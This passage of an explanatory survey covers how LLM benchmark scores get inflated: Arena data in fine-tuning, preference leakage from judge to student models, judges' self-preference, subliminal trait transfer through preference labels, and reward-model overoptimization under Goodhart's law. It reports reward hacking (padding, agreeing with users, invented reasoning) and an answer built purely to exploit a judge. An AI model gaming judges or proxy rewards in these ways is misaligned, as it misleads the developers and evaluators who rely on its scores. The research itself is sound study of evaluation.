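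The effect of a leak also depends on when it happens in training. Prompts with good answers usually enter during fine-tuning, which comes near the end and uses much less text than pretraining. The model sees little new text afterwards that could make it forget them, so findings that models forget leaked text over long pretraining runs do not apply.

### Training on Chatbot Arena conversations

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) includes a fine-tuning experiment that shows how much a judged score can rise when training data comes from the same place as the test. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, and wanted to measure the benefit of such an advantage.

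The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere's Command family. Chatbot Arena supplied none of the training examples for one copy, 30% for another and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instruction-following, multilingual, mathematics and programming data. Each copy trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples counting any repeats. The researchers did not tune the settings or the mixture any further.

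The models then answered Arena-Hard's 500 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct instead of the benchmark's usual baseline. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

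The win rate rose by 26.4 points, a relative gain of 112%, and most of the increase came with the first 30%. Chance can't explain a difference this large, even with only 500 prompts, but it is much harder to say what the model learned.

The model may have learned to handle the kind of question Arena users ask. Singh and colleagues note that the site's users lean towards developers and ask many puzzles and mathematics problems, and for this reason they call Arena-Hard an "in-distribution" test. Practising on such questions is training on the test task, but part of the gain could be real improvement.

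The model may also have learned a style of answer. According to the description of the training setup, the data consists of samples from Arena battles, the site's head-to-head comparisons. The description leaves out which models wrote the answers and whether the winning answers were chosen. A broad sample of battles would include answers from OpenAI's models, which are related to the GPT-4o judge. Imitating those answers could raise the win rate even on questions unlike Arena-Hard's. If the training used only winning answers, the model would have learned what human voters like, and GPT-4o may often agree with them.

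The remaining possibility is that test questions leaked into the training data. Singh and colleagues call Arena-Hard held out, but they describe no step for removing its prompts, or near-copies, from the training data. Some overlap could arise by accident, since people often ask the same things. In a separate analysis of 197,217 conversations that Cohere's models received through the Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Counting very similar prompts raised the figure to 9%.

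Overlap on that scale would explain only part of the gain. If 9% of Arena-Hard's prompts had close copies in the training data, and the model went from winning 23.5% of those comparisons to winning all of them, its overall win rate would rise by about 7 points, leaving 19 points unexplained. The overlap could have been much larger if the training sample included the conversations from which the Berkeley researchers selected Arena-Hard's prompts. It could also have been smaller, since they kept only specific, demanding prompts, which probably recur less often than greetings and well-known riddles.

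The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each increase in Arena data brought more Arena-like questions, more answers from Arena models and more chances of overlap with Arena-Hard. It also left less room for Cohere's other data, so the models differ in that respect too. Keeping the Arena prompts but replacing the answers with ones from an unrelated source would show how much the answers mattered. Retraining without any near-copies of Arena-Hard prompts would show how much the leaked questions mattered.

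Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains are specific to the Arena. The scores are weak evidence for this, because fine-tuning on conversations can make a chatbot much more useful without teaching it many new facts, as the earlier results for LLaMA-7B suggest. A better comparison would use open-ended questions from outside the Arena, with people grading the answers.

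LMArena, which operates the Arena, raised a different objection to the experiment in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argues that the 112% gain is not evidence of gains on Chatbot Arena itself, because it was measured on Arena-Hard, which uses no human votes. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* does attribute the figure to Arena-Hard, but Singh and colleagues treat that benchmark as a stand-in for the Arena because of its 98.6% correlation with human rankings. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. LMArena is right that only human votes could show whether people would also prefer the new answers, and the experiment did not collect any.

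## How do a judge's preferences get into a model's training data?

A model can learn a judge's preferences by training on answers that the judge or a related model wrote, or on labels that mark which of two answers the judge prefers. Both kinds of data were already common in 2023, when developers of small open chatbots began to compete on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Some of those developers pointed out the problem in their own work.

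### Early warnings from developers

The AI company Hugging Face trained its chatbot Zephyr-7B on both text and ratings from GPT models. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team first fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO) on UltraFeedback, which contains 64,000 prompts with four answers each, all rated by GPT-4. For each prompt, the highest-rated answer became the preferred one, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

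The finished model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-4 assigned both these scores and the ratings used in training. Tunstall and colleagues listed this as a limitation of their study because GPT-4 was known to favor models distilled from it.

A month later, researchers at UC Berkeley released Starling-7B, which was trained on GPT-4's rankings of seven answers to each of 183,000 prompts. Zhu, Frick and colleagues report in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha* that the training raised the model's results on two benchmarks judged by GPT-4, from 7.81 to 8.09 on MT-Bench and from an 88.5% to a 92.0% win rate on AlpacaEval. Its score on MMLU, which has an answer key, fell from 64.3 to 63.9. The developers wrote, in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*,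 that beating existing models is feasible "when the gold reward model is GPT-4's preferences", and suggested adding human preference data to match what people like.

Neither team estimated how much of its score came from preferences specific to GPT-4. Such an estimate would require a second judge and a second model trained on data from another source.

### Students that learned from a judge's answers

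Li and colleagues set up this comparison in *Preference Leakage*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In symbols, their definition of preference leakage is

E[*J*(*x*, *y*)] > E[*J′*(*x*, *y*)],

where *y* is the answer to prompt *x* from the student, the model that learned from the generated answers. *J* is the related judge, *J′* is the equally able but unrelated one, and E is the average over prompts and answers. Li and colleagues count two models as related if they are the same model, if one descends from the other through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs, or if they belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They put the extra score down to features such as style, format and wording, which the student copies from its training answers and which *J* happens to like.

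For the main experiment, the researchers drew 30,000 prompts at random from UltraFeedback. Three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered all of them. The researchers then fine-tuned two student models on each teacher's answers, one from Mistral-7B and one from Qwen2.5-14B. They started from versions without chat training because that training might already have included another model's answers. Students with the same base model then competed on the questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the teachers judged their answers.

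The training prompts and the test questions came from different collections, but Li and colleagues do not report checking for overlap. Any overlap would have helped both students in a pair, since they trained on the same prompts, and much of that benefit would cancel out. Overlap could still have widened the gap between the judges, because on a leaked question each student could repeat its teacher's answer to that teacher.

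The researchers summarized each pairing in a preference leakage score. Let *a* be the win rate that a student gets from its own teacher, and *b* the win rate it gets from its opponent's teacher. The score measures how far *a* lies above the average of the two, as a share of that average:

(*a* − (*a* + *b*)/2) / ((*a* + *b*)/2) = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*).

A student that wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher judges therefore gets 24%. The preference leakage score is the mean of this figure and the opponent's, which is calculated the same way.

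One AlpacaEval pairing compared a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's outputs with a model trained on Gemini's. The GPT-4o student won 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged and 36.8% when Gemini judged, so its win rate under its own teacher was 19.9% higher than its average across the two judges. The Gemini student won 63.2% when Gemini judged and 44.9% when GPT-4o judged, so its win rate under its own teacher was 16.9% higher than its average. The mean of these two increases is 18.4%.

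The table shows the average scores on the two benchmarks. It includes a later round with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an additional judge.

| The two judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
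| Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Every pair that includes Gemini has a clearly positive score. Llama's scores with GPT-4o and Claude are close to zero.

### What the leakage score measures

AlpacaEval has no ties, so one student's win is always the other's loss. In the worked example, both halves of the score therefore come from the same gap of 18.3 percentage points between GPT-4o's verdicts and Gemini's. The score measures how much the two judges disagree in favor of their own students, but it doesn't measure which one is right. If people would also have preferred the answers of GPT-4o's student 55.1% of the time, GPT-4o was accurate and Gemini caused the whole gap. If people would have preferred them 36.8% of the time, the reverse is true.

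The design also departs from the definition, which compares a related judge with an unrelated one. Here the second judge is unrelated to the student but taught its opponent. If GPT-4o and Gemini each favor their own student by nine points, the gap between them is 18 points. The third judge, which taught neither student, also graded every pair, but the score excludes its verdicts.

A score near zero is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't rule out leakage. Suppose GPT-4o and Llama both favor long answers with headings, and both students learn to write them. Both students' win rates would be inflated against any outside model, but the two judges would agree, so the score would be zero. The bottom rows of the table show only that those judges have similar preferences, at least where their students' answers differ.

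Human grades can help show which judge is biased, and Li and colleagues collected a small set. Three people compared the student models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, agreeing 78.6% of the time on average. Relative to their majority vote, Gemini favored its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. With only 100 questions, each human win rate has a margin of error of about ten points, so the results are only weak evidence for this ranking.

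The effect's existence is better established than its size. When the researchers resampled Arena-Hard's 500 questions 10,000 times, the scores for GPT-4o with Gemini and for Llama with Gemini were all significantly above zero. But rewording the judge's instructions raised the Mistral students' score for GPT-4o with Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard. The score for Llama with Gemini is 13.1% in the main results but 7.4% in the resampling test, and the paper does not explain the difference.

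### Related judges, methods and models

To save money, Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests only on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. This pair scored highest among the Mistral pairs, so the results below start from a high baseline.

| Link between judge and student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
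| Judge's student wrote them, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Judge's student wrote them, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote them | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A model from a newer series in the family wrote them | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Judge labeled preference pairs (DPO) | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Judge's answers served as examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

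The second and third rows cover inheritance, where a Mistral model trained on a judge's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. The new model was not trained on anything the judge had written, but the average scores were still 19.3% and 22.3%, slightly below the 23.6% for direct training. A developer who distills an open model could therefore give their own model GPT-4o's preferences without using GPT-4o or knowing that the open model's developers had.

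The effect is weaker within a family. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the answers and their close relatives GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged them, the score was 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%. The older models may share fewer preferences with the newer ones. But they are also weaker judges, and randomness in verdicts pulls every win rate towards 50%, which lowers the score whether or not preferences leaked.

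For the DPO test, the researchers first fine-tuned the students on human-written answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then each labeled the better of two answers to the same prompts. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score of 5.2% to DPO, which they expect to memorize less than imitation does. The training data could also explain it. In imitation, a student learns from every word of the judge's own answers, while a DPO label only indicates which of two existing answers the judge preferred. The two judges' labels would also be identical wherever they agreed. Training students to imitate answers that the judge preferred but did not write would separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

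In the last row, the base model saw four of the judges' answers as examples in each prompt but was not trained on any. The score was slightly negative.

Mixing in answers from other sources weakens the effect but does not remove it. Li and colleagues replaced part of the training set with answers written by humans or by various other models, leaving 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the judge. The score rose with the judge's share, and they found no threshold below which the effect disappeared.

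Smaller students tended to have higher scores. Among Llama 3 models, the average fell from 26.8% at one billion parameters to 23.4% at eight billion. The pattern is less regular among Qwen2.5 models, where the three-billion-parameter model scored highest, at 35.4%, and the smallest, with half a billion, scored 31.1%. Bordt and colleagues found the opposite pattern for contamination, with larger models gaining more from leaked questions. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to memorize particular answers but can still learn a format that appears in thousands of them.

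The score also varied by subject. GPT-4o sorted the benchmark questions, and the score was lowest in mathematics and higher in programming and writing. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, which leaves less room for a judge's taste. Language made less difference than subject, with Qwen3-8B students averaging 32.1% when trained and tested in Chinese and 25.7% in English.

### What the students copied

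A judge might favor its students, the models trained on its data, because it recognizes their answers. To test this, Li and colleagues showed each judge two answers and asked which came from its student. GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that judges are bad at recognizing their students, but that may be wrong for Llama. If all its replies were valid, choosing incorrectly 70% of the time would mean that it could tell the two answers apart but usually picked the wrong one.

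A much smaller program could identify the students. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on 80% of the answers from three students and had it classify the rest. It identified the correct student 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. BERT had labeled examples to learn from and the judges had none, so their results aren't directly comparable, but BERT's accuracy shows that the students' answers differed consistently. Earlier work by Wadhwa and colleagues, cited in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), similarly found that students' outputs often kept identifiable traces of their teachers.

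To find out which traces the judges were rewarding, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the students' answers. Separate rewrites removed distinctive style, format and wording, and each was meant to keep the content the same. Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, so Gemini 2.0 took its place as judge.

| | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
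| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording removed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format cut the score nearly in half for the GPT and Gemini pair, but by less than a quarter for the Llama and Gemini pair. Surface features clearly contribute, but their exact shares are uncertain because having the same model reword both students' answers probably makes the answers more alike in every respect. Li and colleagues do not report a rewrite that targeted no particular feature, which would have measured this effect.

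### Evidence from a real leaderboard

The students in these experiments learned from only one or two sources, while commercial chatbots learn from many. Li and colleagues therefore looked for the same bias on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge. They compared the rankings of 41 models on AlpacaEval and LMArena. Vicuna, an early open chatbot trained on conversations with OpenAI's models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena, and the judge itself ranked one place higher.

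This evidence is weak. The average covers three sizes of Vicuna, which gained four places in total. The paper does not report how far an unrelated model typically moves between the two leaderboards, and a shift of one or two places among 41 could easily be chance. The leaderboards also differ in their questions, not just in who grades the answers. WizardLM-13B, from another family of models trained on OpenAI's outputs, was among the 41 but not in the calculation. Li and colleagues explain that few developers document which models they distilled, so a larger test would be hard.

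### Judges that prefer their own kind of text

A judge may favor text that resembles its own even before anyone has trained a student model on the judge's output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model's tendency to favor its own outputs over texts from other models and people. This preference is a bias when human graders would consider the texts equally good.

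In one experiment, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B summarized 2,000 news articles, then compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by humans. When two models judged the same pairs, their average confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so they could not both have been right. Like the leakage score, this shows that the judges disagree, but not which one is biased.

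Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models prefer their own texts because they recognize them. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, with examples from only 500 articles, raised their accuracy above 90%, and their self-preference rose with it. In another test, the researchers swapped the labels that told the judge who had written each summary. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labeled as their own, but Llama showed no clear change on either dataset. The researchers present these results as evidence for their hypothesis but not as proof. Recognition seems a poor explanation for preference leakage, because GPT-4o favored its student models' answers while barely beating chance at identifying them.

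Familiarity is a better candidate. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and it may rate text more highly if the text is easy for it to predict. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. No model judged its own answers, so the answers from a judge's own family always came from a different model in that family.

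Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is a misleading measure of bias, because it ignores differences in the quality of the answers. By that measure, Qwen favored its own family by 16 points and Yi did not favor its own at all, but the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers the best of the four and Yi's the worst. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes the same criticism of earlier work on self-preference, since a model that writes better answers ought to give itself higher marks.

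Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and compared the judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the others. Yi's answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both families gained 7.6 points from a related judge, while Gemma gained 8.4 and Llama 3.4. The effect was practically unchanged after accounting for human verdicts on the 248 comparisons that had them. However, the two human graders agreed on only two-thirds of their items, so the check could have missed small differences in quality.

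On average, judges assigned each word fragment about twice the probability if a model from their own family had written the text. When the researchers added this difference in predictability to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family shrank by 61%. They caution that familiarity may not explain all of that reduction, since good writing may also be easier to predict. Training a student model on a judge's answers should make the student's text more predictable to that judge, so the same mechanism could produce preference leakage. Li and colleagues did not measure predictability.

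Other studies find the bias in many judges, but not all. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost none in two older Claude models, while Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found self-preference in newer models too. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were somewhat less likely to call an answer unacceptable if it came from a model in their own family.

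### Judges trained by other judges

Developers sometimes replace an expensive judge (the teacher) with a small open model trained on its verdicts. The small model can learn to favor the teacher's writing. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this teacher preference bias. It arises in the judge's training, whereas preference leakage arises in the training of the chatbot under test.

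Researchers trained Mistral-7B as a judge on two public collections of GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations, then had it judge MT-Bench comparisons in which GPT-4 had written one of the answers. People had preferred GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time. The trained judges preferred it between 68.6% and 75.9% of the time, depending on the training data. Part of the difference may arise because people could call a tie, which counts against GPT-4 in the human figure, while the trained judges had to pick a winner.

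A harder test used pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately flawed answer and another model had written a better one. Judges trained by GPT-4 chose the better answer 18.2% of the time on one collection of pairs and 25.3% on the other. Judges trained by GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same comparisons did so 26.9% and 31.4% of the time. Training by GPT-4 made the judges worse, but both kinds did so badly that most of the failure must have another cause, such as how persuasive the flawed answers were.

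The trained judges learned the bias from GPT-4's explanations as well as its verdicts. When Liu and colleagues kept only the training examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same winner, the judges trained by GPT-4 still did worse on the flawed answers, by 5 to 7 points. GPT-4's explanations tended to praise features typical of its own writing, such as depth and extensive citations, and the trained judges gave weight to the same features even when an answer was off topic.

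On ordinary comparisons, the judges trained on GPT-4's output agreed with people slightly more often than those trained on GPT-3.5's, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose the GPT-4-trained judges. A chatbot distilled from GPT-4 would then be graded by a judge trained on output from the same model, even though the benchmark may seem independent of OpenAI.

### Traits that pass through labels and scores

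A judge usually labels meaningful answers, so a student model can learn from the text what the judge likes. In 2026, two groups tested whether a judge's preferences still pass to a student when the text is meaningless. They built on subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In the 2025 study, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher model with a favorite animal came to prefer the same animal, although the sequences never mentioned it.

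Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had the student write the numbers itself. The student, Qwen2.5-7B, continued each list of numbers in five different ways. A second copy of the model acted as judge, with an instruction that it loved a certain animal, for example cats. For each continuation, the researchers calculated

Δ*s* = log P(numbers | judge loves cats) − log P(numbers | neutral judge),

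which measures how much more probable the numbers became when the judge had that instruction. They labeled the continuation with the highest Δ*s* as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, and trained the student on these pairs with DPO. As a check, they trained another copy with the labels reversed.

They then asked both copies for their favorite animal in 50 differently worded questions. The copy trained on normal labels gave cats a higher probability than the reversed copy did on 82% of the questions. The figure was 96% for lions and 52%, about chance, for pandas. Each label contains one bit of information, so the preference must have built up across thousands of them.

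A benchmark judge, however, delivers its verdict in text, and nobody subtracts a neutral judge's opinion from it. When Magistrali and colleagues had the judge choose in writing between two lists of numbers, the figures fell to 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the preference mostly moved the wrong way. Training the bias into the judge as well as stating it in the instructions raised the figure for lions to 84% but left cats at 2%.

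In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed the subtraction and used the judge's full score as the reinforcement learning reward. The students were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the student's own base model with a preference for one animal, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to the text. To isolate the effect of the animal, Kim and Choi repeated each run with a judge that preferred a different one.

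The preference passed to the student in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. Two patterns in the judges' choices partly explain how. Judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and in the number lists they slightly preferred larger or smaller numbers depending on their animal. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, the transfer disappeared.

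These effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animals that students actually named hardly changed. In further runs, judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers passed some of those qualities on to the students' answers.

The transfer also seems to depend on a close match between judge and student. When a Llama model judged a Qwen student or the reverse, the judge's preference still affected its scores, but it favored different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer. A small Llama model trained on GPT-4o's labels is also mismatched with its judge, so these experiments give little reason to expect hidden traits to pass between the two. The student can still learn the preferences visible in the answers GPT-4o chooses.

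## Why does a score stop measuring quality once it is optimised?

Many of the features a judge rewards, such as detail and clear organization, make answers better, so a model that learns them usually improves at first. But if training keeps pushing the score up, the score can stop tracking quality. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, and economists encountered it long before chatbot developers did.

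### Four kinds of failure

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when people try to use them for control. A better-known wording, from the 1990s, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a score stops measuring quality once it is optimised. In a judged benchmark, the goal is good answers and the measure is the judge's score.

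Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. Selecting the highest scores also selects for errors that happened to raise them. If a developer tests twelve versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is probably partly due to luck.

In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range, but optimization moves outside that range. Longer answers tend to be better among ordinary answers, so a judge may reward length. A model trained on that judge's verdicts can then keep lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a text on the theory of AI agents, compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes sharply outside the familiar range.

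Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score by changing something that does not affect the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who drills students in general test-taking skills, which weakens the link between their results on two tests. On a chatbot benchmark, answers with headings might be more accurate because careful writers tend to use headings and check their facts. Training a model to add headings would then raise its score without making its answers more accurate.

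Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Benchmark designers want to rank models correctly, while developers want a high rank and know how the judge works. The irrelevant answer that reached an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 is an extreme case, since it was designed only to exploit the judge.

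### How much of a gain is noise

The regressional case is simple to calculate. Suppose a judge's score for an answer is *S* = *X* + *Z*, where *X* is the answer's quality, *Z* is an error independent of quality, and both are normally distributed. We want to know the average quality of answers with a given score.

Because *X* and *Z* are independent, the covariance of *X* and *S* is just Var(*X*). The variance of *S* is Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*). Dividing the first by the second gives the slope of the line that best predicts quality from score, and for normal distributions this line is exactly the conditional average:

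E[*X* | *S* = *s*] = E[*X*] + (*s* − E[*X*] − E[*Z*]) · Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it also holds approximately for non-normal errors that stay within a narrow range.

If quality has a variance of 1 and the judge's error has a variance of 0.5, the slope is 1/1.5, or two-thirds. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then on average 2 points better, and the remaining point is error. If the judge's error had a variance of 3, only a quarter of the higher score would reflect better quality.

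The slope can be small but is never negative, so a higher score still means higher expected quality, however strictly a developer selects. The judge's scores only overstate the improvement. If true quality falls while the score rises, something besides independent normal noise must be contributing.

This reassuring result depends on very large errors being very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens to quality when someone keeps only the answers above some score and then raises that threshold. If quality has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it and light-tailed, meaning that larger errors quickly become rarer, expected quality keeps rising. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, expected quality eventually returns to the average for all answers, because enormous scores then almost always come from enormous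 errors. It doesn't end up below that average, because a good answer is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a bad one.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where too much optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

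Heavy tails are probably not the main worry for chatbot judges. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, including the one behind Starling-7B, whose scores for 16,000 pieces of text from a Llama chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. A judge that gives marks out of ten also can't make an enormous error. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and judges' known biases support that doubt. For example, a judge that overrates long answers makes larger errors as answers get longer, and training can push a model to write longer answers.

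### An experiment with two scores

To find out whether true quality falls, a researcher needs a second measure that the training does not optimise. Human grades would be the natural choice, but plotting a detailed curve takes a great many of them, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a model's grades instead.

The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, as their gold standard. This gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90,000 of these choices to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and used the gold model only to check the results.

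They optimised the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy's scores to update the model itself.

One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" out of 10 answers, which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. Out of 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. Out of 30,000, it chose a description of a pothole, which both models scored highly. Results for single prompts vary erratically like this, but the averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

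The horizontal axis of those curves shows how far optimization has moved the answers away from the original model's. Gao and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If the original model gives answer *y* with probability π₀(*y*), and the optimized one gives it with probability π(*y*), then

KL = Σ π(*y*) · log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the original model gave a certain answer one time in eight and the optimized model always gives it, the KL divergence is log 8, or about 2.1 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-*n* sampling there is a formula,

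KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

which gives 1.4 nats for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the researchers worked with its square root, *d* = √KL.

They found that the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If *R* is the gain in gold score since the start, the curves followed

*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* · *d*) for best-of-*n* sampling, and

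*R* = *d*(*a* − *b* · log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient *a* describes how steeply quality rises at first, and *b* describes how strongly it then declines. Both depend on the proxy, and the values for one method cannot be used for the other. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

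Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n* sampling, the slope is zero when *a* − 2*bd* = 0, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and has height *a*²/(4*b*). For reinforcement learning, the slope is zero when *a* − *b* log *d* − *b* = 0, so the peak is at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and its height is *b* times that distance.

With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2 for best-of-*n* sampling, quality peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. The table adds a proxy whose score rises by 1.5 for each unit of *d*, so two-thirds of its earliest gains are real, as in the example with noise.

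| Answers per prompt (invented example) | KL, in nats | *d* | Gain in proxy score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.78 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 2.85 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 4.74 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 0.00 |

Sampling 60,000 answers instead of 100 raises the proxy score by 1.89 and slightly lowers quality. The decline is slow because best-of-*n* sampling can only choose among answers the original model would write. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each step starts from the model the last step produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

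Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. The proxy score rises faster than the gold score at first, which they attribute to regressional Goodhart. They expect the gold score's fall to be mostly extremal Goodhart, because the optimized answers increasingly differ from those in the proxy's training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, names three behaviours that together widen the gap between the two scores: padding answers, agreeing with the user and inventing reasoning.

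### What changes the curve

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. With the amount of training data fixed, true quality peaked higher as the proxy grew, and *b* fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies, but going over the same 2,000 four times did not.

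A language model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from being optimised, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Because the comparison covered only two sizes, it is weak evidence about much larger models.

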